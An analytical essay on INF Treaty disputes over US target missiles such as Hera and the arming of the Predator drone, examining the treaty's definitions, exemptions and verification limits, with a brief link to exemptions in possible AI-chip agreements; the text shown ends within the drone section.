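# Disputes over target missiles, armed drones and Aegis Ashore launchers under the INF Treaty, and their bearing on exempt AI hardware

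## What the INF Treaty banned and how it defined a missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never to have such missiles again. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987. It entered into force on 1 June 1988 and ended in August 2019.

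By the treaty's last years, Russia, one of the former Soviet republics that inherited it, maintained that three kinds of US equipment breached it: rockets used as targets in missile defence tests, armed drones, and the launchers at land-based missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. Russia first complained about the target rockets in about 2000, but it could object to the launchers only after 2009, when the United States announced its plans for land-based sites. The United States replied that all three kinds of equipment were exempt or fell outside the treaty's definitions. Both positions rest on the wording of a few paragraphs. An agreement to limit AI chips would probably raise a similar drafting problem, since it would have to exempt some chips and explain how to recognise them.

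### Why the two governments made the treaty

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of 5,000 kilometres. It could reach Western Europe, North Africa, the Middle East and most of Asia from its bases, according to the narrative in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. NATO responded in December 1979 with a "dual-track" decision. It would station 464 US ground-launched cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and meanwhile the United States would try to negotiate limits.

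Reagan offered in November 1981 to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. Soviet negotiators refused for years, walked out when the first US missiles arrived in 1983, returned in 1985, and accepted the elimination of the whole class in July 1987. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate with the State Department's article-by-article analysis, explains two American demands about its scope. US negotiators wanted a worldwide ban because the Soviet missiles were mobile, so a limit in Europe alone would have achieved little. They also wanted the ban to cover missiles with ranges down to 500 kilometres, because the shorter-range Soviet SS-12 and SS-23 could do many of the same jobs as the SS-20.

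The parties listed their existing missiles by name. The American missiles were the Pershing II, the BGM-109G cruise missile and the Pershing IA, and the Soviet missiles were the SS-20, SS-4, SS-5, SS-12 and SS-23. Each side also had to scrap a missile that it had tested but never deployed. The State Department puts the total at 2,692 missiles, and the usual split is 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) records that the Soviets eliminated the last of 654 SS-20s in May 1991.

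The treaty required both parties to destroy their existing stock of these missiles, and Article VI barred them from producing or flight-testing such missiles in future, or producing launchers for them. According to the White House analysis, the treaty banned flight tests because a country that secretly built a missile would probably be detected if it tested the missile adequately, and could not rely on it without realistic tests. Flight tests were the activity each side could best observe, and much of the treaty's later legal language depends on them.

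### Any warhead, but only from the ground

Despite the word "nuclear" in its name, the treaty banned both nuclear and conventional missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). This was deliberate, but Richard Perle, the Pentagon's senior arms control official until 1987, urged senators to change the treaty so that the United States could keep ground-launched cruise missiles with non-nuclear warheads. Administration officials attacked the idea as a "verification nightmare", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles*. An observer who sees a cruise missile only from the outside, or in a satellite picture, may be unable to tell what warhead it carries.

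The negotiators based the ban on where a missile was launched from. A cruise missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres was illegal on a truck, but an identical one was legal on a ship, submarine or bomber. Both countries could therefore keep building long-range missiles for their navies and air forces. Because the legal and illegal missiles could be identical, a party might have to show which kind it had.

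### The definitions in Article II

Paragraph 1 of Article II, as reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), defines a ballistic missile as "a missile that has a ballistic trajectory over most of ...". Such a missile burns its engine at the start and then coasts, like a thrown stone. Paragraph 2 defines a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that sustains flight through the ..." for most of its flight. In practice, this means a missile that flies on wings.

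The treaty uses these definitions to define the terms in the ban. A "ground-launched ballistic missile" (GLBM) or "ground-launched cruise missile" (GLCM) is one that is launched from the ground and "is a weapon-delivery vehicle". Paragraphs 5 and 6 then divide GLBMs and GLCMs by range. Shorter-range missiles can fly from 500 up to and including 1,000 kilometres, and intermediate-range missiles can fly more than 1,000 but not more than 5,500. The parties had 18 months to destroy their shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy their intermediate-range ones. The distinction hardly matters for anything built later, because both classes were illegal.

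Article II has fifteen definitions, but none for "missile" on its own. It defines a ballistic missile as a kind of missile, so a reader has to know already what a missile is. It defines a cruise missile as a type of "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle", which is a broader term. Taken literally, that phrase also fits a pilotless aircraft that takes off from a runway, drops a bomb and returns.

The State Department's analysis for the Senate paraphrases the same paragraph but defines a cruise missile as "a missile that is an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle", which adds a condition that the treaty's own sentence lacks. On that reading, an object must be a missile in the ordinary sense before the test of wings and engine applies. The extra words are weak support for that reading, however, because they may be only loose paraphrase, the White House message does not explain them, and the Soviet Union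 had not agreed to the American analysis.

### One test counts for the whole type

Article VII contains what the State Department's lawyers called type rules. Under these rules, if one object counts in a certain way, so does every object of the same type. Under paragraph 1, if a party has flight-tested or deployed a ballistic or cruise missile for weapon delivery, all missiles of that type count as weapon-delivery vehicles. Under paragraph 2, if one GLBM or GLCM is an intermediate-range missile, every GLBM or GLCM of its type counts as one.

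If a country builds fifty rockets of one type and flies forty-nine with scientific instruments and one with a dummy warhead, all fifty become weapon-delivery vehicles. A dummy is enough because the White House analysis counts a test with "any type of warhead device or simulation thereof". According to the same analysis, the drafters gained a rule under which an accuser has to prove only one case, since proving something about each individual missile would be hopeless with satellites and radar.

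The rule works well against a party that wants to pass off its weapons as research rockets, but it also covers genuine research rockets that share a design with an old weapon. Part of the argument then becomes what counts as a "type", which Articles II and VII do not define. Two governments can disagree, in good faith or bad, about how much a missile must change before it becomes a different type.

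### Two ways of measuring range

Paragraph 4 of Article VII defines the range of missiles that the parties had not listed by name. The range of a ballistic missile is the longest distance to which its owner has tested it. The range of a cruise missile is the greatest distance it can cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the Earth's surface from launch to impact.

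Under the treaty, a ballistic missile's range is the farthest its owner has flown it, while a cruise missile's range is the farthest it could fly on its fuel. A ballistic missile with enough fuel for 700 kilometres therefore stays outside the treaty as long as its owner never flies it beyond 450. A cruise missile with enough fuel for 900 kilometres is covered even if its owner has never flown it farther than 300.

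Radars and satellites can follow a ballistic missile test from start to finish, so the distance flown is more or less a fact. To work out a cruise missile's range, an outsider has to estimate the size of its fuel tank, the efficiency of its engine, and the height and speed at which it normally flies, since low flight through dense air uses more fuel. Article VII gives no figures for a "standard design mode". A government that denies an accusation about a cruise missile can therefore point to the missile's short test flights, and the accuser must answer with an engineering estimate, which may rest on secret intelligence.

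### What "weapon-delivery vehicle" came to mean in 1988

The signed text used the term "weapon-delivery vehicle" without fully explaining it. In May 1988 US Senate leaders put off the floor debate because they wanted four problems settled first, the Los Angeles Times' *INF Pact Debate Put Off in Jolt to Summit Hopes* reported. One was the lack of a firm definition of the term. The others were the verification of "futuristic weapons", Soviet interpretations of the inspection rules, and the modernisation of American surveillance satellites.

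Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met in Geneva on 11 and 12 May. On the second day their governments exchanged diplomatic notes, which the State Department has published. The American note, from the negotiator Max Kampelman, proposed a definition that the Soviet reply accepted in full. A weapon-delivery vehicle is any ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres that a party has flight-tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". A weapon is "any warhead, mechanism or device" designed to damage or destroy a target it is directed against. The notes include weapons based on "current or future technologies", but exclude interceptor missiles, for which the treaty has a separate rule. They also record a common understanding that the treaty does not cover vehicles that deliver no weapon.

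Several things follow from this wording:

- The test concerns what a party has done with a missile in trials or in the field. A rocket strong enough to lift a warhead is not for that reason a weapon-delivery vehicle.
- The words "or be used as" bring in a missile that does its damage by its own impact, with no separate warhead.
- The sentence starts from "any ground-launched ballistic or cruise missile". It settles which missiles are weapons and takes for granted that the reader knows which objects are missiles.

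Neither of the 1988 notes mentions drones or remotely piloted vehicles. Nor does the State Department's analysis of the treaty articles, or the Agreed Minute that negotiators signed on the same day as the notes, whose eleven points deal with matters such as which buildings inspectors may enter and how to measure the inside of a launch canister. This omission can be read in two ways. Perhaps nobody in 1988 thought of a returning aircraft as a missile, so nobody saw a need to exclude it. Or perhaps the parties chose broad words and are bound by them. The reference to future technologies does not decide the matter, because it describes the weapons that a missile carries, and the notes' references to future missiles are limited to missiles "as defined by the Treaty".

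The legal weight of the notes is clear, however, because the two governments agreed at the end of May that the notes and the Agreed Minute had the same force as the treaty. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to write the new understandings into its approval, according to a Los Angeles Times (1988) report of 26 May.

According to another Los Angeles Times (1988) report, the senators also voted 72 to 27 for a condition that bound the White House to the meaning its officials had given the treaty in the hearings, unless the Senate approved a change. In a message of 10 June, Reagan objected that the condition apparently sought to alter the law of treaty interpretation (Reagan Library, 1988). Whoever was right about the US constitution, this was an arrangement within the US government. The officials' testimony could restrain later US governments, but it did not commit Moscow to anything.

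### How each side could check on the other

The parties began by exchanging data. A memorandum attached to the treaty listed every missile, launcher and related installation that each side had on 1 November 1987, with locations, dimensions and photographs. Each side had to update the list every six months for as long as the treaty lasted, and to notify the other when it moved or destroyed a missile.

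Inspectors then checked the list by counting missiles at the declared bases in 1988. They also watched the destruction and confirmed that bases had closed. For 13 years after entry into force, each side could visit the other's current and former missile sites at short notice, 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 visits in all. During the same period, American inspectors could continuously monitor the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a former Pershing plant in Magna, Utah. These rights expired at the end of May 2001.

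The White House message fairly called the scheme unprecedented in scope, but inspectors could go only to the places on the list. At American insistence, the parties excluded missile factories, apart from the monitoring at the two gates. Maynard Glitman, the chief US negotiator, told senators that his side was as confident as it could be of detecting violations but that "there is no way that we can be 100%", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Key Arms Pact Concessions, Negotiators Say*.

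The greater limitation for the later disputes was that inspectors were there to count items that both sides already agreed were treaty missiles. An American and a Russian officer could agree on a target rocket's length and diameter to the centimetre and still disagree about whether the treaty applied to it. After May 2001, neither side could insist on an inspection.

That left "national technical means", the treaty's phrase for each country's own satellites, radars, ships and aircraft. Article XII forbade either party to interfere with these or to hide things from them. They work well for tracking a ballistic missile in flight and counting large objects in the open, but are much less useful for finding out what software a launcher contains or what its owner intends to do with it.

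Article XIII set up the Special Verification Commission to handle disagreements. If either party asked for a meeting, the other had to attend, and the two would try to "resolve questions relating to compliance" and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. In its first years the commission did useful work on practical matters, such as inspection procedures at Votkinsk in December 1988. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took an active part in carrying out the treaty.

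But the commission consisted of the parties themselves, and Article XIII provides for no vote, neutral chairman, outside expert or appeal to a court. The commission could therefore resolve a question only if both sides agreed on the answer. If they didn't, the accusing party could repeat its accusation, respond in kind, or withdraw under Article XV on six months' notice.

### Questions to ask of a disputed object

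The treaty banned an object only if it met the criteria in the first four questions below and was not exempt under the fifth. A launcher had no range or warhead of its own, so its status depended on the missiles that it, or another launcher of its type, had held or fired.

1. Is it a missile? For anything with wings, this means deciding how much weight to put on the word "vehicle" in Article II.
2. Is it ground-launched? A missile built for ships or aircraft was legal, and a land-based test launch did not change that if the launcher met certain conditions.
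3. Has its owner flight-tested or deployed it, or any other missile of its type, to carry or be used as a weapon?
4. Is its range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, by longest test for a ballistic missile or by fuel for a cruise missile?
5. Does an exemption apply? The main ones covered missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects in the air or in space, and booster systems that a party used only for research and development.

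## The dispute over target missiles from the 1990s

The exemption for booster systems came into dispute because of a US rocket called Hera. In the 1990s the United States was developing defences against theatre missiles, which are ballistic missiles that fly a few hundred to a few thousand kilometres within one region. Two of these defence systems needed realistic targets for testing: PAC-3, a new version of the Patriot, and THAAD, which could intercept missiles at greater heights.

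A theatre defence has to detect a launch, track the missile, tell it apart from debris or decoys, and hit it. How hard this is depends largely on the missile's range. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile that flies 500 kilometres on the path that needs the least energy climbs to about 125 kilometres and arrives at about 2.2 kilometres per second. One that flies 1,000 kilometres climbs to about 250 kilometres and arrives at about 3.1 kilometres per second. A defence that can stop the slower missile may fail against the faster one, so a target missile with a range below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold is a poor substitute for a longer-range one.

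In the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *The Use of "Hera" Missile Violates the INF Treaty* (2000), Gennady Khromov, who had taken part in the INF negotiations, accepted that intermediate-range missiles made the most suitable targets and that firing at a regular one was the most convenient way to refine a defence. But the treaty forbade both countries to have such missiles, and he thought the Pentagon should instead have fired at ballistic missiles with ranges under 500 kilometres, used "aviation boosters" (presumably rockets released from aircraft, which the treaty did not cover), or relied on modelling. He believed the Americans had rejected these options because they were more complicated and more expensive.

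### What Hera was

Hera consisted of the second and third stages of the Minuteman II, a three-stage intercontinental missile that the United States was retiring. By Khromov's figures, it weighed about 10.8 tonnes at launch and could fly up to 1,000 kilometres. He mentions "certain modifications" to the stages but doesn't describe them. He also says "some sources" reported that Hera used guidance parts from Pershing missiles. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*, the United States used Hera to imitate hostile missiles in tests of THAAD and PAC-3, and flew it at the White Sands range in New Mexico.

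Removing a stage from an intercontinental missile, as was done to make Hera, is also a quick way to make an intermediate-range weapon, and Russian officers were discussing that step at the time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that in June 2000 General Vladimir Dvorkin, the head of a military research institute, said Russia could bring back the SS-20 by taking one stage off its Topol intercontinental missile and giving it three warheads instead of one.

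In the published exchanges, the United States defended Hera under the booster exemption, not as a Minuteman II on a short flight. A ballistic missile that had flown more than 5,500 kilometres was outside the treaty even if its later flights were shorter. But the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a 1988 letter in which the State Department told senators that a missile could count as a new type, and so come under the treaty, if its long flight had used a different configuration of stages from its shorter ones. Hera had no Minuteman first stage, so its configuration differed from the Minuteman II's.

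### The conditions of the exemption

Paragraph 12 of Article VII covers booster systems "which might otherwise be considered to be intermediate-range or shorter-range missiles", so the drafters expected that an exempt rocket might look and fly like a banned one. In the text reproduced by the Arms Control Association, a party may build such systems only from "existing types of booster stages". Their launches do not count as flight tests of banned missiles if the party meets four further conditions on the origin of the stages, the purpose of the flights, the number of launchers, and their kind and location.

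The paragraph requires booster stages to be of existing types but gives no date by which they had to exist. Article III lists the existing types of missile by name, but the treaty has no such list for booster stages. DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), which reproduces much of a State Department fact sheet, gives the American version of the rule as existing types "as of June 1, 1988", the day the treaty entered into force. Khromov, describing the US position in 2000, put the cut-off at the signing, six months earlier. Some date must be implied, because without one any new stage would count as existing once it was built, and the condition would exclude nothing.

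The choice of date made no difference to Hera, because the Minuteman II had been in service since the 1960s. The modifications could have mattered more if they were extensive, because Russia might then have argued that the stages were no longer of an existing "type", a word the treaty leaves undefined. Khromov did not press this argument.

A booster could not use stages from the missiles named in Article III. The only American ballistic missiles it named were the two Pershings, so Hera, which used Minuteman II stages, met this condition. Unnamed Russian sources in Interfax's *Russia Wants U.S. To End Hera Ballistic Missile Production* (2000) nevertheless complained that the Minuteman II was due for elimination "under the treaty".

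The same sources said that Hera contained the guidance system of the Pershing II, which does appear there. However, the condition applies only to stages, and a guidance set is not a stage. The Congressional Research Service adds that the parties could remove guidance sets from missiles before destroying them and reuse the sets in systems that the treaty did not limit. Hera was such a system only if the booster exemption covered it. Without the exemption, Hera was illegal regardless of its guidance system. The complaint about guidance therefore added little to the legal case, though it helps to explain why Russian officials found the rocket suspicious.

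The treaty allowed each party up to 35 launchers for booster systems at any one time. The published Russian complaints do not include a claim that the United States exceeded this number. But the treaty did not limit how many boosters a party could build or store, and Interfax's sources warned that the United States would soon be able to deploy "hundreds of such missiles".

The launchers had to be fixed, above ground, and located at research and development sites named in the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding. This condition addresses much of the fear of hundreds of missiles, because a force that can fire only from a few dozen exposed pads, whose positions the enemy knows, would be unlikely to last long in a war. The SS-20 and the Pershing II, by contrast, had mobile launchers, which are much harder to find.

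According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, the Russian news agency ITAR-TASS cited "informed sources" who said that Hera's Pershing guidance and its flights at White Sands confirmed that it was a mobile missile able to carry a nuclear warhead. Neither fact shows this. White Sands is a test range where the US armed forces have fired many kinds of rocket, and a launch there does not show whether the launcher was mobile. The exemption would not have covered a Hera launched from a truck, but the Russian press reports give no evidence that the United States launched one that way.

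Paragraph 6 of Article IX required each party to tell the other the date and place of every booster launch at least ten days in advance. Paragraph 12 barred the inspectors who visited missile bases from the research sites. Russia could therefore watch a launch with its own satellites and other sensors, but had no right to examine the rocket beforehand. According to the State Department's fact sheet, the United States gave Russia "notification and documentation" for its target launches, so Russia would have known about the flights whose classification it disputed.

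### What the boosters were allowed to test

The main disagreement was over the remaining condition, which allowed a party to use booster systems only for research and development, "to test objects other than the booster systems themselves".

Khromov read "objects" as payloads that a booster carries into the upper atmosphere or beyond, such as an experimental instrument or a new re-entry vehicle that engineers want to test. He argued that Hera did not fit this description because the United States was using it to test a missile defence, which had to find and destroy the rocket itself rather than a payload.

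The State Department replied that it was testing the missile defence system. In its fact sheet, it restated the condition more plainly, saying that a party must not use the missile "to test its own booster system". The department said the purpose of the launches was to develop US defences, not the targets.

The American reading is closer to the text. The paragraph excludes only the boosters from the "objects" that a party may test. An interceptor and its radar are plainly not boosters, and in ordinary English a marksman uses a target to test a rifle. Paragraph 3 of the same article also uses "objects" in a sense unrelated to cargo. It exempts missiles built to intercept "objects not located on the surface of the earth", which must include incoming missiles.

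Khromov's reading has some support too. A "booster" normally boosts something, which suggests that the thing under test sits on top of it. Khromov also took part in the negotiations. But he was writing about thirteen years later, and his paper cites no draft, minutes or exchange between the delegations to show that both sides understood the word as he did. His account is some evidence of what the Soviet side intended, but much weaker evidence that the two sides shared that intention.

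Under Khromov's reading, neither country could legally launch a realistic theatre-range target from the ground, even though the treaty expressly exempted the interceptors that such targets were used to test. The American reading would have let a country fly a 1,000-kilometre missile repeatedly, learn how reliable it was, and store as many as it liked. The treaty's ban on flight tests was meant to prevent countries from gaining that experience. The concern was reasonable, because a government that later wanted a weapon would start with a tested rocket. However, the launcher rules reduced the danger, and a target programme would not by itself prove that a warhead worked. In December 2019, after the treaty had ended, the United States flew a ballistic missile of the formerly banned range.

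Interfax's sources made one allegation that would have counted against Hera on either reading. They said it was "widely known" that the United States had at first tested Hera "as a separate unit", apparently meaning without a defence system to engage it. If those flights were meant to show whether Hera worked, the United States was testing the booster itself. The sources gave no dates or flight records, and no other published account confirms the claim. The allegation still points to a practical difficulty, because engineers would ordinarily want to fly a new target before relying on it in an expensive interception test. A party could stay within the rule by having its radars track the first flight and calling that the purpose, but the treaty uses the word "only", and an outsider might doubt that tracking was the flight's only purpose.

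The US government's second defence was that the treaty "explicitly permits the use of older booster stages for research and development", including in targets, as Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in December 2014. The Congressional Research Service, which reports his testimony, adds that the target missiles had never carried warheads. The United States had therefore never tested or deployed them for weapon delivery, so they did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned missile.

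This argument is less secure than it appears. The American analysis of 1988 treated a flight with a simulated warhead as a test for weapon delivery, and a target that imitates an enemy missile may need to imitate its warhead too. The United States could answer that it was simulating another country's weapon in order to shoot it down. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on the purpose of the flight, which brings the argument back to paragraph 12.

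### What Russia could verify

Russia had no right to inspect the research sites, so it had to rely on launch notices, satellites and other sensors, and whatever documents the United States chose to supply. These were good enough for checking some of the conditions but nearly useless for others.

| Condition | What Russia could observe | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Existing type of stage | Rough size of the rocket, and its performance in flight | Changes inside the stages |
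| No stages from listed missiles | Differences in size from the Pershing, which Soviet inspectors had measured | Reused guidance and other internal parts |
| Research use, to test something other than the booster | Whether an interceptor flew at the same time | The purpose of a flight without an interceptor |
| At most 35 launchers | Fixed pads in satellite photographs | Whether a given pad served boosters or other rockets |
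| Fixed, above ground, at a declared site | The launch point and the structures there | Whether similar rockets could also use a mobile launcher |
| Ten days' notice | Whether a notice preceded each launch | Very little |

The conditions on launchers were therefore the easiest to check, and Russia said least about them in its published complaints, apart from loosely alleging that Hera was mobile. The condition about purpose was the hardest to check. If a flight ended in an interception, its purpose was clear, but a Hera that flew alone could have been part of a radar exercise, an interception test in which the interceptor failed to launch, or a trial of the rocket, and these might look much the same from a distance.

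Better observation would not have settled the dispute, because Khromov and the State Department agreed that Hera was a target for missile defence tests and agreed in substance about what it was made of. They disagreed about whether use as a target was permitted. An inspection could have resolved the rumours about mobile launchers and helped with the claim about solo flights, but the two governments had to agree on the meaning of "objects".

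### The exchanges from 1999 to 2017

The State Department said in December 2017 that Russia had first raised its concerns "approximately 18 years ago", which would be about 1999. The United States says it answered them "in great detail" in the Special Verification Commission. Khromov noted that such exchanges are normally confidential, and no detailed record of these has been published. The dispute reached the newspapers in November 2000, when, in his words, "the patience of one of the parties was apparently exhausted".

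On 15 November unnamed Russian sources told Interfax that Moscow had demanded an end to the Hera tests and the destruction of the stock. They called the programme "a direct and significant violation" of Article VI, which banned the production and flight-testing of intermediate-range missiles. They said US defence officials had replied in consultations that Hera was a target simulating an incoming missile, and a booster that paragraph 12 allowed. Khromov's paper followed on 20 November.

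The commission met in Geneva in mid-December, but the agreement it reached on 14 December was on another subject. Disarmament Diplomacy's *START, INF* (2000) reports that the delegations signed arrangements to end the inspections at Magna and Votkinsk the following May. It also mentions a Russian Foreign Ministry statement of 22 December that again referred to Hera, so the session had evidently not satisfied Moscow.

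Russian officials also brought up the Oka, which the treaty lists as the SS-23. General Vyacheslav Romanov of the Russian general staff said in February 2001 that Hera was exactly the kind of missile that the treaty had abolished, according to RFE/RL's *Moscow Says U.S. Rocket Test Violates 1987 Accord* (2001). He said that the Oka had a similar range and that Moscow had scrapped it because the Americans insisted. The comparison of ranges is doubtful. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Soviet view was that nobody had ever tested the Oka to 500 kilometres, while Hera could fly about twice as far. If anything, the difference strengthened the Russian grievance, because the Soviet Union had destroyed a missile that it considered below the treaty's limit and the United States was now flying a rocket well above it.

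Russia probably also had a tactical motive. It was trying to keep the United States in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. A Russian military newspaper speculated in November 2000 that the leaks about Hera were part of that effort. Romanov said in March 2001 that Russia might stop observing the INF Treaty if the United States left the 1972 treaty. This motive is better evidence about the timing of the complaint than about its merits, because a complaint can be useful in bargaining and still be legally sound.

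Russia also complained about targets that the United States might build later. The Defence Ministry reportedly worried that stages from retired Minuteman III missiles could extend Hera's range from 1,000 to 5,000 kilometres. In January 2001 the Foreign Ministry warned against building a target from the second and third stages of the Peacekeeper, a ten-warhead intercontinental missile. It said this would amount to creating an intermediate-range missile "under the guise" of a target. The foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, repeated the warning in June.

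The exemption would apply to these rockets much as it did to Hera, because both the Minuteman III and the Peacekeeper were in service before the treaty was signed and neither is on the Article III list. Paragraph 12 sets no maximum range for a booster within the treaty's limits, so on the American reading a target that could fly 5,000 kilometres was as legal as one that could fly 1,000. From Russia's point of view, the exemption's weakest feature was that its conditions covered the parts, purpose and launch pads but not the finished rocket's capabilities.

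After 2000, the Special Verification Commission did not meet again until 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, although either party could have called a meeting. Russia publicly raised the target missiles again in July 2014, just as the United States accused it of testing an illegal cruise missile. Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine, quotes a Russian Foreign Ministry statement that listed targets among Russia's "many complaints" about American conduct. The ministry said only that the targets had "similar characteristics" to intermediate-range missiles, without naming a rocket or any of the conditions in paragraph 12.

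Thomas Moore, a former arms control specialist on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, criticised this vagueness in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) and asked which characteristics Moscow meant. He also pointed to New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which prohibited converting offensive missile silos to missile defence use or the reverse. Russia had agreed to exclude from this ban five silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that the United States had already converted. Moore described these as launchers for target missiles, and asked why Russia had accepted them if it really believed that such launches broke the INF Treaty.

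The argument is weak. The New START provision concerns silos converted to hold interceptors, so Russia's acceptance of it is not direct evidence of its position on targets. An INF-range target fired from a silo would not have qualified for the booster exemption, because paragraph 12 required launchers above ground. A target that had flown farther than 5,500 kilometres would not have needed the exemption. Russia did conclude a major arms treaty with the United States while the target launches continued, and did not make their end a condition. This suggests that targets ranked low among Russia's priorities, but it does not amount to consent, because governments often set one dispute aside to settle another.

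In its December 2017 fact sheet, the State Department went through the conditions again and said the United States had met them all. It still gave missile defence research as the purpose of the launches, essentially the same answer Khromov had rejected in 2000.

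## Armed drones and the meaning of "missile", 2000 to 2019

The dispute over armed drones was about whether a pilotless aircraft that fires its weapons and flies home is a missile at all, rather than about an exemption, as the Hera dispute was. American officials argued over this among themselves before they had to answer Russia. By September 2000 the State Department's lawyers had concluded that the Predator, a reconnaissance drone, would become a banned cruise missile if the Air Force armed it. The Air Force suspended its planned tests that autumn while other government lawyers reviewed the question.

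### How the Predator came to carry missiles

In July 1993 John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, set out requirements for a drone that could fly 500 miles (about 800 kilometres) from its launch point, stay over a target area for at least 24 hours and carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors. The result was the Predator, which American crews flew over Bosnia in the mid-1990s. Deutch's memorandum appears in the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a set of documents that the journalist Richard Whittle collected for a book on the drone.

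The INF Treaty did not restrict the unarmed Predator drone, because the diplomatic notes of May 1988 recorded that the treaty did not cover vehicles that deliver no weapon. In 1999 General John Jumper of the US Air Force had his engineers experiment with fitting laser designators to the Predator. A designator marks a target with laser light so that a weapon, usually from another aircraft, can home in on it. The laser itself destroys nothing, so a Predator carrying one still delivered no weapon.

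Jumper announced on 1 May 2000 that he would arm the Predator, which he called "the next logical step". American pilots had struggled to find and hit mobile targets during the Kosovo war of 1999, and he wanted the aircraft that found a target to be able to attack it. His engineers chose the Hellfire, a 98-pound Army anti-tank missile that followed a laser spot. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, a committee of government lawyers would have to decide whether an armed Predator, whatever weapon it carried, met the INF Treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile.

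The United States had armed drones before it signed the INF Treaty. In December 1971 an Air Force squadron fired a Maverick missile from a modified Firebee, a drone normally used as a target. The US Navy had a small drone helicopter that carried torpedoes and nuclear depth bombs, but it never used them in combat and retired the helicopter in 1971. According to Air & Space Magazine, the INF Treaty prompted Congress to give the Pentagon's joint drone office authority over "nonlethal" drones only.

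The treaty doesn't mention drones, and its negotiators may have overlooked them. But members of Congress evidently imposed that restriction because they saw that the ban on cruise missiles might cover armed drones. Americans had therefore noticed the problem before Russia had any reason to raise it. The restriction doesn't prove that the ban did cover armed drones, since legislators often keep programmes well clear of anything that might be illegal.

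### The State Department's objection

On 8 September 2000 Colonel James Clark forwarded an e-mail to the Air Force's assistant vice chief of staff. In it, another officer warned that the State Department's opinion, if it prevailed, would be a "serious setback" for the Predator and for plans to build an unmanned combat aircraft. Later that month Jumper told General Mike Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, that the opinion should not be allowed "to stand or to ripen", and Ryan agreed.

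Ramon Lopez reported in the trade magazine Flight International that November that the flight tests, due to start on the 17th, were on hold. Major General Michael Kostelnik, who commanded the Air Force's weapons development centre, told him that lawyers were working on the matter "as we speak". The plan was for a Predator to fire two Hellfires from low altitude, one at a target marked by a laser on the ground and one at a target marked by the drone itself.

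Even two test shots mattered because of the type rule. If an armed Predator was a cruise missile, one flight test for weapon delivery would have made every Predator a weapon-delivery vehicle, including those the Air Force had bought only for reconnaissance. The test itself would also have been a breach, since Article VI banned flight tests as well as production. The Air Force therefore had to settle the legal question before testing the weapon.

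Lopez wrote that the Predator's unrefuelled range fell within the treaty's limits of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Deutch's requirements allow a rough check. Flying 800 kilometres out and 800 back covers 1,600 kilometres. Circling for 24 hours in between at 130 kilometres an hour, roughly the Predator's cruising speed, adds about 3,100. The total is about 4,700 kilometres on one load of fuel.

By this calculation, a drone that had the same endurance and circled at more than about 160 kilometres an hour would exceed the upper limit of 5,500 kilometres and fall outside the treaty, even if drones counted as cruise missiles. The Reaper, a later American drone larger and faster than the Predator, might have escaped the ban this way. The negotiators had set the upper limit to separate intermediate-range missiles from intercontinental ones, and can hardly have meant it to make a drone legal because it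 could circle for longer.

### How the Pentagon cleared the tests

On 21 December 2000 Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, told the Air Force that the INF Treaty and other arms agreements permitted the armed Predator. He also cleared the X-45A, an experimental jet that was the first American drone designed from the start to carry weapons. Flight International reported that Pentagon lawyers believed the Predator trials would not break any treaty, and that senior officials had allowed the Air Force to proceed.

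The US government has kept its written reasons secret. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Whittle's account, the decision followed an intervention by Richard Clarke of the National Security Council staff. Clarke pointed out that a cruise missile had a warhead by definition and that the Predator had none. He considered the Predator only a platform, with landing gear, that was meant to return to base after a mission.

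Clarke knew the treaty's background because he had been a deputy assistant secretary of state when the two governments negotiated it. He also had a stake in the Predator, since he was urging his superiors to use an unarmed version to look for Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. His argument has two parts, and the one about warheads is poor. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile doesn't mention a warhead. A warhead matters only at the next step, in deciding whether the missile is a weapon-delivery vehicle, a term the 1988 notes defined broadly. The notes counted a device designed to destroy a target as a weapon, and that description fits the Hellfire an armed Predator carries.

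Clarke's point about landing gear and returning to base is better, and it became the core of the public American position. It is not known whether the secret legal reasoning also relied on it, and the published documents do not show whether the State Department's lawyers changed their minds or lost the argument. The Defense Department, which wanted the weapon, issued the clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department reviews its own programmes for compliance with arms agreements, and it found no violation in any of the three programmes that Russia complained about.

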